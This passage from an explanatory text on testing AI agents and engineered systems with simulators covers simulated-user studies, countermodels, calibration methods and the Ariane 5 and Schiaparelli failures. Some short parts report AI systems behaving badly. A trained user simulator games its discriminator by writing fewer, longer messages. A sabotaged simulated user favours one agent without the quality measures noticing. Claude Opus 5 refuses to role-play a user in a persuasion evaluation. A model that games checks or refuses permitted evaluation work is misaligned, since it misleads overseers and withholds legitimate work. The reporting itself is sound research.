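Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants in the United States who mostly speak Standard American English and Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with the Standard American English speakers and 39.4 percent with the AAVE speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group took part.

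The calibration error was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. The simulated results were therefore least accurate for the US group that the agent served worst. The two groups differed in both race and dialect, so the study can't show that wording alone caused the gap.

The table compares participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited outside the United States.

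| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. In all these groups, the simulation overestimated how often the agent would succeed on the easiest tasks.

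### People who asked chatbots for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested a situation where a failed conversation could do more harm than a wrong exchange. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of patients, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. For each patient, participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

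The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or trusted website. They collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024, so all three models were well over a year old when the article appeared.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2 percent. People without chatbots did about as well at choosing a course of action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

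In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began with an incomplete description. Participants added to the description later in only 7 of those 16. They also often left the chatbots' relevant suggestions out of their answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as participants gave one in their answers. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants named, 38.7 percent were relevant, so participants were not much better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

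Examination questions did not reveal this problem either. Bean and colleagues gave the models standard medical benchmark questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80 percent correctly while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it succeeded.

### Simulated patients

In a separate experiment, Bean and colleagues examined whether simulated users would have revealed the problem that testers miss when they leave out real ones. They replaced each participant with GPT-4o, which received the patient's description and talked to one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. They ran ten conversations for each chatbot and description, 300 in total.

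The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent, better than real people on both measures. One possible reason is that telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training, so it could still recognise a good suggestion from a chatbot.

A simulator that is always too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which cases cause people the most trouble. Bean and colleagues found only a weak relationship between simulated and human success rates in choosing a course of action. A simulated rate 10 points higher for one description than another went with a human rate that was higher by an average of 3.3 points with GPT-4o, 3.1 with Llama 3 and 2.0 with Command R+. They found no relationship for naming conditions, where the corresponding figures were −0.1, −1.7 and −0.1 points.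 Each estimate comes from only ten descriptions and has a wide margin of error, so the experiment may have missed a modest relationship.

The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and description, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course or all ten chose a wrong one. People using the same chatbot for the same case often reached different answers. Running more simulated conversations would mostly have repeated the same result.

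The researchers added this experiment after registering their plan for the main study. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people will get better results with them. Their participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, and a frightened patient might describe their own symptoms better or worse.

### When the customer resembles the agent

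A simulated customer that runs on the agent's own model, or a close relative of it, may be easier for the agent to serve. The customer may word its requests in ways the agent readily predicts and leave out only details the agent would infer anyway. The test would then be close to self-play. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the patients so that every chatbot would be tested on the same ones, but this made GPT-4o the only chatbot tested on copies of itself.

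The τ-bench results don't show such an advantage. GPT-4o succeeded less often when GPT-4o simulated the customer than when Kimi K2 Thinking or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its results varied least from run to run when it was paired with itself, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest that similar models may give more stable results, but they had only three runs per pair. They also tested only one agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an easy customer for any agent. To separate the effect of pairing similar models from the effect of an easy simulator, researchers would need to test several agents with several simulators in every combination, as in a cross-play matrix.

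There is some evidence that agents adapt to the simulator they train with. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, were trained on a version of the retail tasks, one with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and the other with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy scored higher than the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 with the larger. But the researchers trained each agent only once, used 34 test tasks and found that which simulator was better to train with depended on when they stopped training. The result concerns familiarity gained in training, and neither simulator was related to Qwen.

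Developers might not notice if a simulator favoured one agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sabotaged simulated users in ten ways and checked whether three existing sets of measures of simulator quality gave them lower scores. In one version, they told the simulated user to excuse a particular agent's errors and praise it more warmly. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the three sets detected it. The sets detected five or six of the ten kinds of sabotage, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

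The effect of a simulated user's lenience depends on how the agent is scored. In τ-bench, the agent fails if the simulated customer accepts the wrong lamp, because the final database is wrong. When the simulated user also judges the work, the same lenience raises the agent's score.

### Attempts at more faithful simulators

The easiest approach is to change the simulator's instructions. The Carnegie Mellon researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

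Seshadri and colleagues prompted their simulated customer to be polite only once or twice per conversation, with mixed results. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a name and city typical of a country improved the match with participants from India by 7.9 points but worsened it by 8.6 for participants from Kenya. A prompt that improves the average could therefore make the simulation worse for some users.

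Automating the search for a better prompt may not help much. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search engine users, reports that a single hand-written prompt did as well as a program that repeatedly revised its prompt. Training the model further removed this limit.

Researchers train some simulators, such as UserLM-8B, on the human side of recorded conversations so that they write like users instead of assistants. Assistants score lower with UserLM-8B, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) says this exposes weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. The Carnegie Mellon researchers instead think such simulators lower scores by failing to follow instructions. Both effects may occur, and the success rate alone can't distinguish them. For example, if a simulated customer never mentions the second item, the agent fails even if it responds correctly to everything the customer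 says.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained a user simulator on recorded user messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the whole task and for sounding like a person. A smaller network, the discriminator, scored how natural the messages sounded by estimating whether they came from the simulator or a real user.

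When the researchers left the discriminator unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, to keep training from exploiting the same weaknesses. This setup resembles the game that Dann and colleagues proposed for physical simulators.

Gul and colleagues call a simulated conversation valid if it ends properly, meets basic quality checks, conveys at least 80 percent of the task's details and sounds natural. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2 percent of the time, while the best earlier simulator of this type did so 14.1 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much newer than the assistants in the three human studies, usually kept to the task but passed the naturalness test in only 10.2 percent of conversations.

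More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations were unusable even by this lenient definition, which counts a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors classifies it as real. Two of those detectors use the same kind of network as the discriminator used in training. The simulator also trained on conversations with at most five user messages, although some customer-service conversations are longer. Even with valid conversations, developers would still have to compare an agent's success with UserLM-2.0 to its success with people to know whether the simulator's forecasts are accurate.

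Ordinary simulators also have trouble keeping to the script. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, and reports that the user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench-style runs. Developers who check only failed runs would miss these cases. In *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests agents with users played by models from several companies, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task, so the agents received scores of zero that had nothing to do with their ability.

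Zhou and colleagues propose judging simulators by whether they rank agents correctly, whether their simulated users behave like real users as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals and manner of the person it represents. They tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like web apps and documents. None was best on all three measures. One from an earlier project ranked agents most accurately, while the researchers' own simulator produced the most lifelike users, both as a group and individually.

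Their new measures detected all ten kinds of sabotage. This result is partly circular, because the same researchers chose the kinds of sabotage and designed the measures around the same three requirements.

### The case for keeping simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which documents these gaps, still defends simulated users as a fast and repeatable way to compare many agents. It recommends making broad comparisons in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the agents rank the same in both. They should also use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a different set to check it.

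Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators and, where possible, comparing the results with data from a varied group of people. However, the simulators can share a fault, such as excessive politeness.

Bean and colleagues are stricter about medicine. They want developers to test with a varied group of real users before any public release, and suggest that regulators consider such tests too. In their own study, they paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in the results. That is £1.22 per response, excluding the platform's fees and the doctors' time. Yao and colleagues spent about 61 cents on each retail conversation between GPT-4o and a GPT-4 customer. The difference in speed probably matters more than the difference in cost, because the human responses took almost eight weeks to collect.

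## Building a countermodel that fits the evidence

Bean and colleagues could measure how poorly simulated patients predicted real ones because they had also tested real people. Developers without such results yet can still use their existing records to look for a countermodel.

### What counts as a countermodel

Let e(m) be the error of an environment model m, measured as the difference between its predictions and the available data. Developers choose a tolerance ε, and the models that fit the data are

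C = {m : e(m) ≤ ε}.

Let s(m) be the system's score when it runs in m, and r the score it has to reach. A countermodel is a model in C for which s(m) is below r. The lowest score in C,

g = min over m in C of s(m),

is the most that developers can guarantee from the data alone. To claim more, they would have to rule out the model that gives the lowest score, and the data can't do that because the model fits them. Even g is a guarantee only if C contains the real environment or something very close to it. An ordinary simulation test gives s(m) for one member of C, the reference simulator, and this may be far above g.

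If the tolerance is too small, measurement noise can exclude the real environment from C. If it is too large, C will include models that the data contradict. Developers should therefore calculate the tolerance from the noise in their measurements, before they see which models make the system fail.

Suppose the warehouse engineers have logs of 200 real stops at 5 metres per second, all from dry days. The average stopping distance is 1.82 metres, as the simulator predicts, and individual stops vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The engineers accept any model that predicts the average to within 2 centimetres. This restricts the friction coefficient on dry floors to between about 0.69 and 0.71, but not the friction on wet floors or how often floors will be wet. C therefore includes a warehouse where every future stop happens on a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The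 robot hits the obstacle every time in that warehouse, so g is zero. Logs of 20,000 dry stops would narrow the range for dry floors but leave g at zero.

### The procedure

Developers can rarely calculate g because nobody can list every model that fits the data. But a single countermodel is enough to show that g is below the requirement, and developers can look for one by changing the simulator's assumptions one at a time.

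They start by listing the assumptions, then rank them by how much a plausible alternative would change the outcome and how weak the support for each one is. The table shows the result for the braking robot.

| Assumption | Alternative | Extra distance needed | Support for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors are dry | Friction of 0.4 | 1.37 m | None for wet days |
| Obstacles stand still | A person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s | 1.02 m | Site rules keep people out of the aisles |
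| Brakes act at once | Delay of 0.2 seconds | 1.00 m | Logged stopping distances |
| Floors are level | Downhill slope of 5 percent | 0.14 m | Building plans |

The robot has a half-metre safety margin, so a slope alone would not cause a collision. The dry-floor assumption comes first because it has the largest effect and the weakest support.

The engineers replace that assumption and keep the others. In the new model, 5 percent of stops happen on wet floors, where the friction is 0.4, a value they take from measurements on similar floors elsewhere. They then refit the model to the same logs. Since all the logs come from dry days, the friction on dry floors stays at 0.7.

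Refitting matters more when the changed assumption affects the logged runs. With a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the model predicts that the robot needs 2.82 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. But it also predicts 2.82 metres for the logged stops, which took only 1.82. To restore the fit, the engineers would have to raise the friction coefficient to 1.55, which is implausibly high for an ordinary tyre on a warehouse floor, and the robot would then stop in 1.82 metres again and pass. A delay of this size therefore gives no countermodel, and without refitting, the predicted collision would have been a false alarm.

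Next, the engineers check that the new model still reproduces the reference runs. The robot stops in time in all 1,000 dry runs, as before. If it didn't, they could not tell whether a later failure came from the new assumption or from damage they had done to the simulator.

They run the robot on the full mixture of floors only after this, and it collides in 5 percent of stops. If the requirement is a failure rate below 0.3 percent, they have found a countermodel.

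The last step is to name an observation that would tell the two models apart. Here, a stop on a wet floor would do so, because the models' predictions for it differ by 1.37 metres. A developer who can't name one has probably changed something that makes no practical difference, or something that nobody can check before release.

### A term for what the simulator leaves out

Statisticians have a standard way to allow for errors in a simulator. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan introduced it in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), where they describe each real measurement as

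measurement = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here x is the set of known conditions, such as the robot's speed, and θ is the set of unknown values, such as the friction. The simulator's output is η(x, θ), and ρ is a scaling factor that many later users set to 1. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the part of reality that the simulator misses even with the best value of θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown function. Before seeing data, the analyst states how large the discrepancy is likely to be and how closely its values under different conditions are related.

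Without this term, fitting makes θ absorb the simulator's errors. For example, suppose the real brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and the real friction on dry floors is 0.97. The robot still stops in 1.82 metres from 5 metres per second. If the simulator has no delay, engineers will find that a friction of 0.7 fits the logs perfectly, even though it is wrong. Including δ lets them account for the possibility that the simulator may be incomplete, but they can't determine from the logs how much of the stopping distance is due to friction and how much to the discrepancy. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014) that analysts need realistic prior information about the discrepancy to separate the two.

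Prior information matters even more outside the conditions in the data. Suppose the engineers expect the simulator's error in stopping distance to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the logs then show no error on dry floors. Their conclusion about wet floors should depend on the correlation they assumed between the errors on the two surfaces. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation for wet floors falls to 0.5 × √(1 − 0.99²), or 0.07 metres, and the probability that the error exceeds the half-metre margin is less than one in a trillion. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at almost 0.5 metres and the probability is about 16 percent.

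Both calculations use the same logs, so the whole difference comes from the engineers' judgement, and someone who never thought about wet floors could easily choose the higher correlation. The engineers can use a countermodel to check that judgement. Under the first choice, an error of 1.37 metres is 19 standard deviations from zero, which amounts to treating a wet floor as impossible.

### Bounding the failure rate from measured mismatches

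In *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, Reeb, Patel and colleagues at Bosch (2022) look for the worst case instead of assigning probabilities to the simulator's errors. They aim to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a product fails when its components have been measured separately but nobody has yet tested the whole product in the real world. For example, a driver-assistance system combines sensors and controllers from different suppliers, each of which has measured its own component.

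The method needs a simulator built from a model of each component, and pairs of measured inputs and outputs for each real component. It also needs either a sample of the inputs the product will receive in use or a limit on how far these differ from the simulated ones. Reeb and colleagues compare two sets of inputs or outputs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance D between probability distributions that can be estimated from samples.

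For each component, a program gives every measured pair a weight, αᵥ. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Each choice of weights describes a possible world in which the measured situations occur with those frequencies. The program then solves

maximise over α: D(weighted outputs, simulated outputs)
subject to: D(weighted inputs, simulated inputs) ≤ B,

where B is the limit on the mismatch in the inputs. In other words, it looks for the world in which the component's real output differs most from the simulation, among the worlds that respect what is known about the input. The result becomes the limit B for the next component, and so on through the product. At the end, the program considers every distribution of the final output that lies within the last limit, and takes the one with the highest probability of failure. That probability is the bound.

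This is close to calculating g, where C is a set of reweighted measurements. The exact optimisation is difficult, so the program solves an easier version that usually gives the same answer. The program handles up to about 1,000 measurements per component.

Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmark problems with one to five components, setting the failure threshold so that the true failure rate was always 1 percent. They paired accurate and inaccurate simulators with simulated inputs that either matched real use or were biased, and did 40 runs for each combination. They compared the method with two others. One counts failures in the simulator and calculates a 95 percent confidence limit, as the rule of three does when there are no failures. The other trains a second model on the component measurements and adds a safety margin based on how much the two models disagree. The table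 gives the share of runs in which each method's upper limit wrongly fell below the true 1 percent.

| Simulator | Simulated inputs | Worst-case method | Counting failures | Comparing two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Matched | 5.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| Inaccurate | Matched | 0.0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Accurate | Biased | 0.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Inaccurate | Biased | 0.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |

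Counting failures worked when the simulator and its inputs were both right, but gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when the inputs were biased. Comparing two models also ignores the real inputs. Like Orzack and Sober, Reeb and colleagues worry that models may agree because they share a mistake.

The worst-case method was almost always right, but its limits were often very high. On one four-component problem they averaged about 36 percent, and on some problems with biased inputs about 90 percent, when the true rate was 1 percent. Reeb and colleagues say the limits are larger than safety-relevant products would typically require. They suggest using the method as a check before expensive real-world tests, especially when only one component of an existing product has changed.

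Their proof also requires measurements that cover the whole range of inputs the component will meet. The program can give rare situations more weight, but it can't add situations that nobody measured. The warehouse logs contain only dry stops, so the robot passes however the program weights them. If ten of the 200 stops had been on wet floors, the program could have given those ten more weight and found the failures. Engineers have to supply the alternative themselves for conditions with no measurements.

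### Experiments that separate two models

Once engineers have two models that fit the data, they can choose the next experiment for how well it separates them. Repeating the old experiments is usually a poor choice, because both models already fit those results. For the dry and wet friction values, the predicted stopping distances at speed v differ by about 0.055v² metres. At 1 metre per second this is 5 centimetres, no more than the usual variation between stops. At 5 metres per second it is 1.37 metres. Since the number of repetitions needed falls with the square of the difference, one wet stop at the higher speed is worth about 625 at the lower one. (The engineers can use a foam block as the obstacle.)

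The choice is less obvious when the rival model has settings that can be adjusted to fit the new results as well. Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov dealt with this case in *The Design of Experiments for Discriminating between Two Rival Models* (1975). The experimenter treats one model, η₁, as true and lets the other, η₂, choose its best settings θ after the experiment. The design consists of the conditions xᵢ to test and the share wᵢ of tests to run at each. The best design maximises

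min over θ of Σ wᵢ [η₁(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ)]².

The sum is the average squared difference between the models' predictions. Taking the minimum over θ ensures that an experiment's score includes only differences that refitting can't remove.

For example, a friction of 0.97 with a 0.1-second brake delay could explain the dry stopping distance, but so could a lower friction with no delay. The engineers would need to know which is right if they wanted to let the robot approach shelves more closely at low speed, where a delay matters more. If they test only at 5 metres per second, the model without a delay fits perfectly with a friction of 0.7, so the criterion is zero however many tests they run. If they can test at any speed up to 5 metres per second, the best design puts about 85 percent of the tests at 2.1 metres per second and the rest at 5. The model without a delay then misses by about 10 centimetres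 at each speed, even with its best friction value, and a modest number of stops would reveal the error.

The calculation depends on which model the experimenter treats as true and on that model's settings. If the real delay is much shorter than 0.1 seconds, the same tests may be too few to detect it. The design also compares only the models on the list, so it can't detect an error that both share.

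### Ariane 5's first flight

We can use the inquiries into two spaceflight accidents to ask, in hindsight, which countermodel would have exposed a fault. Both accidents involved conventional handwritten software, not AI.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The units were identical, one backing up the other, and their design and software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

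One routine in this software aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because this overlap had once let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error, so both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from one of them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

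Engineers had tested Ariane 5's control system extensively. They tested the inertial units in environmental conditions harsher than they expected for the rocket. At a separate facility, they ran many simulations of the complete flight, including the planned trajectory, faulty equipment and unusual atmospheric conditions. But these simulations used software models in place of the inertial units, so the engineers never tested the real units on the planned trajectory.

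The unexamined assumption was that the horizontal-velocity value would stay small. The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error. Partly to limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, judging that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That judgment was correct for Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and noted that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

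The countermodel would have been a test of the real unit with Ariane 5's motion instead of Ariane 4's. It would have been easy to justify, because the project had predicted that motion for the new rocket and no flight record contradicted it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board says engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable rotated it. After the accident, a simulation using the units' software and the recorded trajectory reproduced the failure.

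The engineers had planned to include the units in the flight simulations. They dropped the plan in 1992 because the units had supposedly passed full qualification on their own, the test signals would not be precise enough, and real equipment could not simulate its own failures. The simulation also updated every 6 milliseconds, while the units updated every 1 millisecond. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the engineers should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system together. It recommended including as much real equipment as possible in such tests and adding trajectory data to the specifications. It also told the project to identify all the implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it would receive, much like the first step of the procedure above.

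### The Schiaparelli Mars lander

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, built to test landing technology, crashed on Mars. Most of the descent went well, but after the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres, the lander swung faster than its inertial measurement unit, the sensor for rotation, could measure. According to the inquiry board's summary, republished by West East Space, while the sensor signalled that it had reached its limit, the guidance software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate. In fact, the lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times per second. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation was soon wrong by about 165 degrees, which made the lander seem almost upside down.

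To get an altitude, the software later multiplied the radar's distance measurement by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical. Because that angle was above 90 degrees, its cosine was negative, and the software calculated that the lander was below the ground. It released the parachute, fired the braking engines for 3 seconds instead of about 30, and shut them down. The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

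*The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) lists the tests done before launch. Engineers tested the parachute in wind tunnels, first at reduced scale and then at full scale, to check the loads on it and how it opened. They tested the radar in the field, ran simulated missions on the lander and its electronics, and simulated the whole descent with a dedicated software package.

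The remaining assumption was in the parachute model. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that the model predicted rotation rates far below the sensor's limit, and that the statistical simulations of the descent included no worst cases. The engineers therefore neither specified how the guidance software should respond if the sensor reached its limit nor measured how the sensor behaved there. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent craft* reports that the rotation was real, so a faulty sensor was not to blame.

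The obvious countermodel has a parachute that swings the lander fast enough to briefly exceed the sensor's limit. Engineers had good reason to consider one, since parachute inflation at supersonic speed is hard to model and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had paid special attention to this kind of swinging before its 2012 Mars landing. But changing the parachute model alone might not have been enough. The guidance team also believed that the sensor's warning would last 15 milliseconds each time, but it lasted longer. Spaceflight101 reports that the landing would probably have succeeded with a shorter warning. A simulation with the violent parachute and the 15-millisecond warning might therefore have ended in a safe landing, which would have reassured the engineers.

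To expose the fault, they would have had to change both assumptions in the same run or put the real sensor into the simulation. Changing one assumption at a time can miss faults like this. Testing all pairs is more thorough but requires many more runs, since a list of 20 assumptions contains 190 pairs. Making the software less dependent on any of the assumptions takes less work. The inquiry board recommended onboard plausibility checks, and a rule rejecting negative altitudes during the descent could have caught this error whatever its cause.

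A successful landing would not have revealed the weakness either. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said in *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) that engineers would probably not have found the other weak spots if the sensor had stayed within its limit and the lander had touched down safely. A later mission could then have used the same design, with a successful flight as evidence for it.

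Both cases benefit from hindsight. An investigator who knows the cause needs to change only the assumption that failed, while the original engineers had many assumptions to check and limited time. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviewers deal with thousands of potential problems and that design errors like this one are not easy to find. Still, the Ariane assumption would have ranked high on a written list, because its failure could shut down both inertial units at once and nobody had checked it against the new trajectory. The Schiaparelli assumption is a harder test of the procedure, because the engineers had a model that supported it and the model was wrong.

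### Whether an adversary can make anything fail

One objection to countermodels is that someone free to invent any environment can always find one in which the system fails. The warehouse floor might be covered in ice, or every obstacle might appear half a metre in front of the robot. The logs don't rule out such events in the future, so the guarantee g would be zero for almost any system, and developers would learn nothing from it.

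This is true of g as defined above, which uses only the data. In practice, developers also have to exclude implausible models that fit the data, and the guarantee then depends on which models they exclude. If the warehouse engineers assume that at most 5 percent of stops will be on wet floors, the guaranteed success rate rises from zero to 95 percent. If they can also show that the friction on those floors never falls below about 0.55, it rises to 100 percent, because the safety margin is large enough. People can then debate whether the robot is safe by measuring how often it stops on wet floors and how low the friction there gets.

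Reeb and colleagues limit their own adversary in a similar way. Without restrictions, the worst-case distribution of a product's output may have a sharp spike just beyond the failure threshold. They therefore assume that larger violations of the threshold are never more likely than smaller ones, and may also limit how abruptly the probabilities can change. These assumptions are reasonable for many products and lower the bound, which makes it more useful. They would be wrong for a product with a distinct way of failing badly, such as a valve that sticks fully open.

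Developers should not set the limits alone, because they may exclude the possibility their simulator leaves out. In effect, Schiaparelli's engineers used their parachute model to decide which rotation rates were plausible. A critic who wants the system to fail is no better placed to set the limits. The inquiries into both accidents recommended bringing in outsiders. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted people from outside the project to review specifications, code and the documents that justify them, and to judge the substance of the arguments rather than just confirm that checks had been made. Spaceflight101 reports that the Schiaparelli board suggested working with other agencies and universities to validate models. It also helps to agree on the limits before running the system, because developers may otherwise be tempted to call a model implausible only after the system has failed in it.

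A countermodel that seems far-fetched can still improve the claim it challenges. Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, recommends that researchers who simulate social behaviour try to break their own results, then work out which condition would restore them. In his teaching example, every agent is in state A or B and prefers A. A scheduler picks agents at random, and each agent moves to A when picked, so eventually all of them are in A. An adversary can prevent this with a scheduler that never picks one of the agents in B. The researcher can then add the condition that every agent is eventually picked, which makes the result true for many schedulers, including the random one. Likewise, the warehouse engineers can claim that the robot stops in time on any floor with friction above 0.55, and the staff can measure the friction of their floors.

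Some countermodels only show that a claim is too absolute. Istrate also considers agents that choose B by mistake with a small probability ε. However small ε is, not every agent ends up in A for good, but each is in A with probability 1 − ε, which is nearly the same for most purposes. Requiring that a robot collide fewer than three times in 1,000 stops, rather than never, avoids trivial countermodels of this kind.

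A countermodel shows that the evidence does not establish that the system will work. That conclusion may still be true, so the objection is also wrong to treat a countermodel as a prediction of failure. In the problem where Reeb and colleagues calculated a worst-case failure rate of about 36 percent consistent with the measurements, the real rate was 1 percent. The 36 percent figure was a correct upper bound given the evidence, but it would have been a badly wrong forecast.

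How much effort to spend on a countermodel depends on how likely it is, how much harm the failure would do and how easily someone can check it. A few test stops on a wet floor would take the warehouse engineers an afternoon. If the robot stops in 2.12 metres, the friction coefficient is 0.6 and the robot has 20 centimetres to spare. The countermodel no longer fits the data, and the engineers have evidence for the claim about wet floors that they had only assumed.

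## Searching a simulator for failures

The warehouse engineers found their countermodel by changing an assumption in the simulator. A simulator can also contain failures that occur under its existing assumptions, but that nobody has noticed because they require rare combinations of conditions. To find these, engineers have to choose which conditions to simulate instead of drawing them at random.

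### Why random runs are not enough

Suppose the engineers redesign the robot to start braking 4 metres from an obstacle, and add wet floors and slow brakes to the simulator. One simulated stop in 1,000 happens on a wet floor. In one stop in 1,000, independently of the floor, the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late. The robot stops in time with either problem alone, but with both it needs 4.19 metres and collides. Both problems occur together in one simulated stop in a million.

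According to the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a failure with probability p takes about 1/p random runs to appear, so the engineers would need about a million runs to see their first collision. Estimating the failure rate takes far longer. With n runs, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np) of the true rate, so reducing it to 10 percent requires np = 100, or 100 million runs. At one second per run, one computer would need more than three years, and the engineers would have to start again after every change to the software.

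*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Corso and colleagues, distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any environmental disturbance that makes the system violate a requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the disturbances. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system will fail. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and probability estimation as sampling methods and covers formal methods separately. Formal methods use mathematical reasoning about all the states a system can reach, which is difficult for a system as complicated as a car in traffic.

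### Falsification

Falsification starts by turning a requirement into a number called robustness, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when the system violates it. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and Smallbone describe robustness as a measure of distance to violation. If a robot must stop before it reaches an obstacle 4 metres away, robustness can be 4 metres minus the stopping distance.

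The table gives this value under several conditions, including an oil spill that lowers the friction to 0.3 and that the simulator draws only once in a billion stops. The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability.

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Robustness | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, normal brakes | 1.82 m | 2.18 m | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| Dry floor, late brakes | 2.82 m | 1.18 m | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 |
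| Wet floor, normal brakes | 3.19 m | 0.81 m | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 |
| Wet floor, late brakes | 4.19 m | −0.19 m | 1 in a million | −13.8 |
| Oil spill, normal brakes | 4.25 m | −0.25 m | 1 in a billion | −20.7 |

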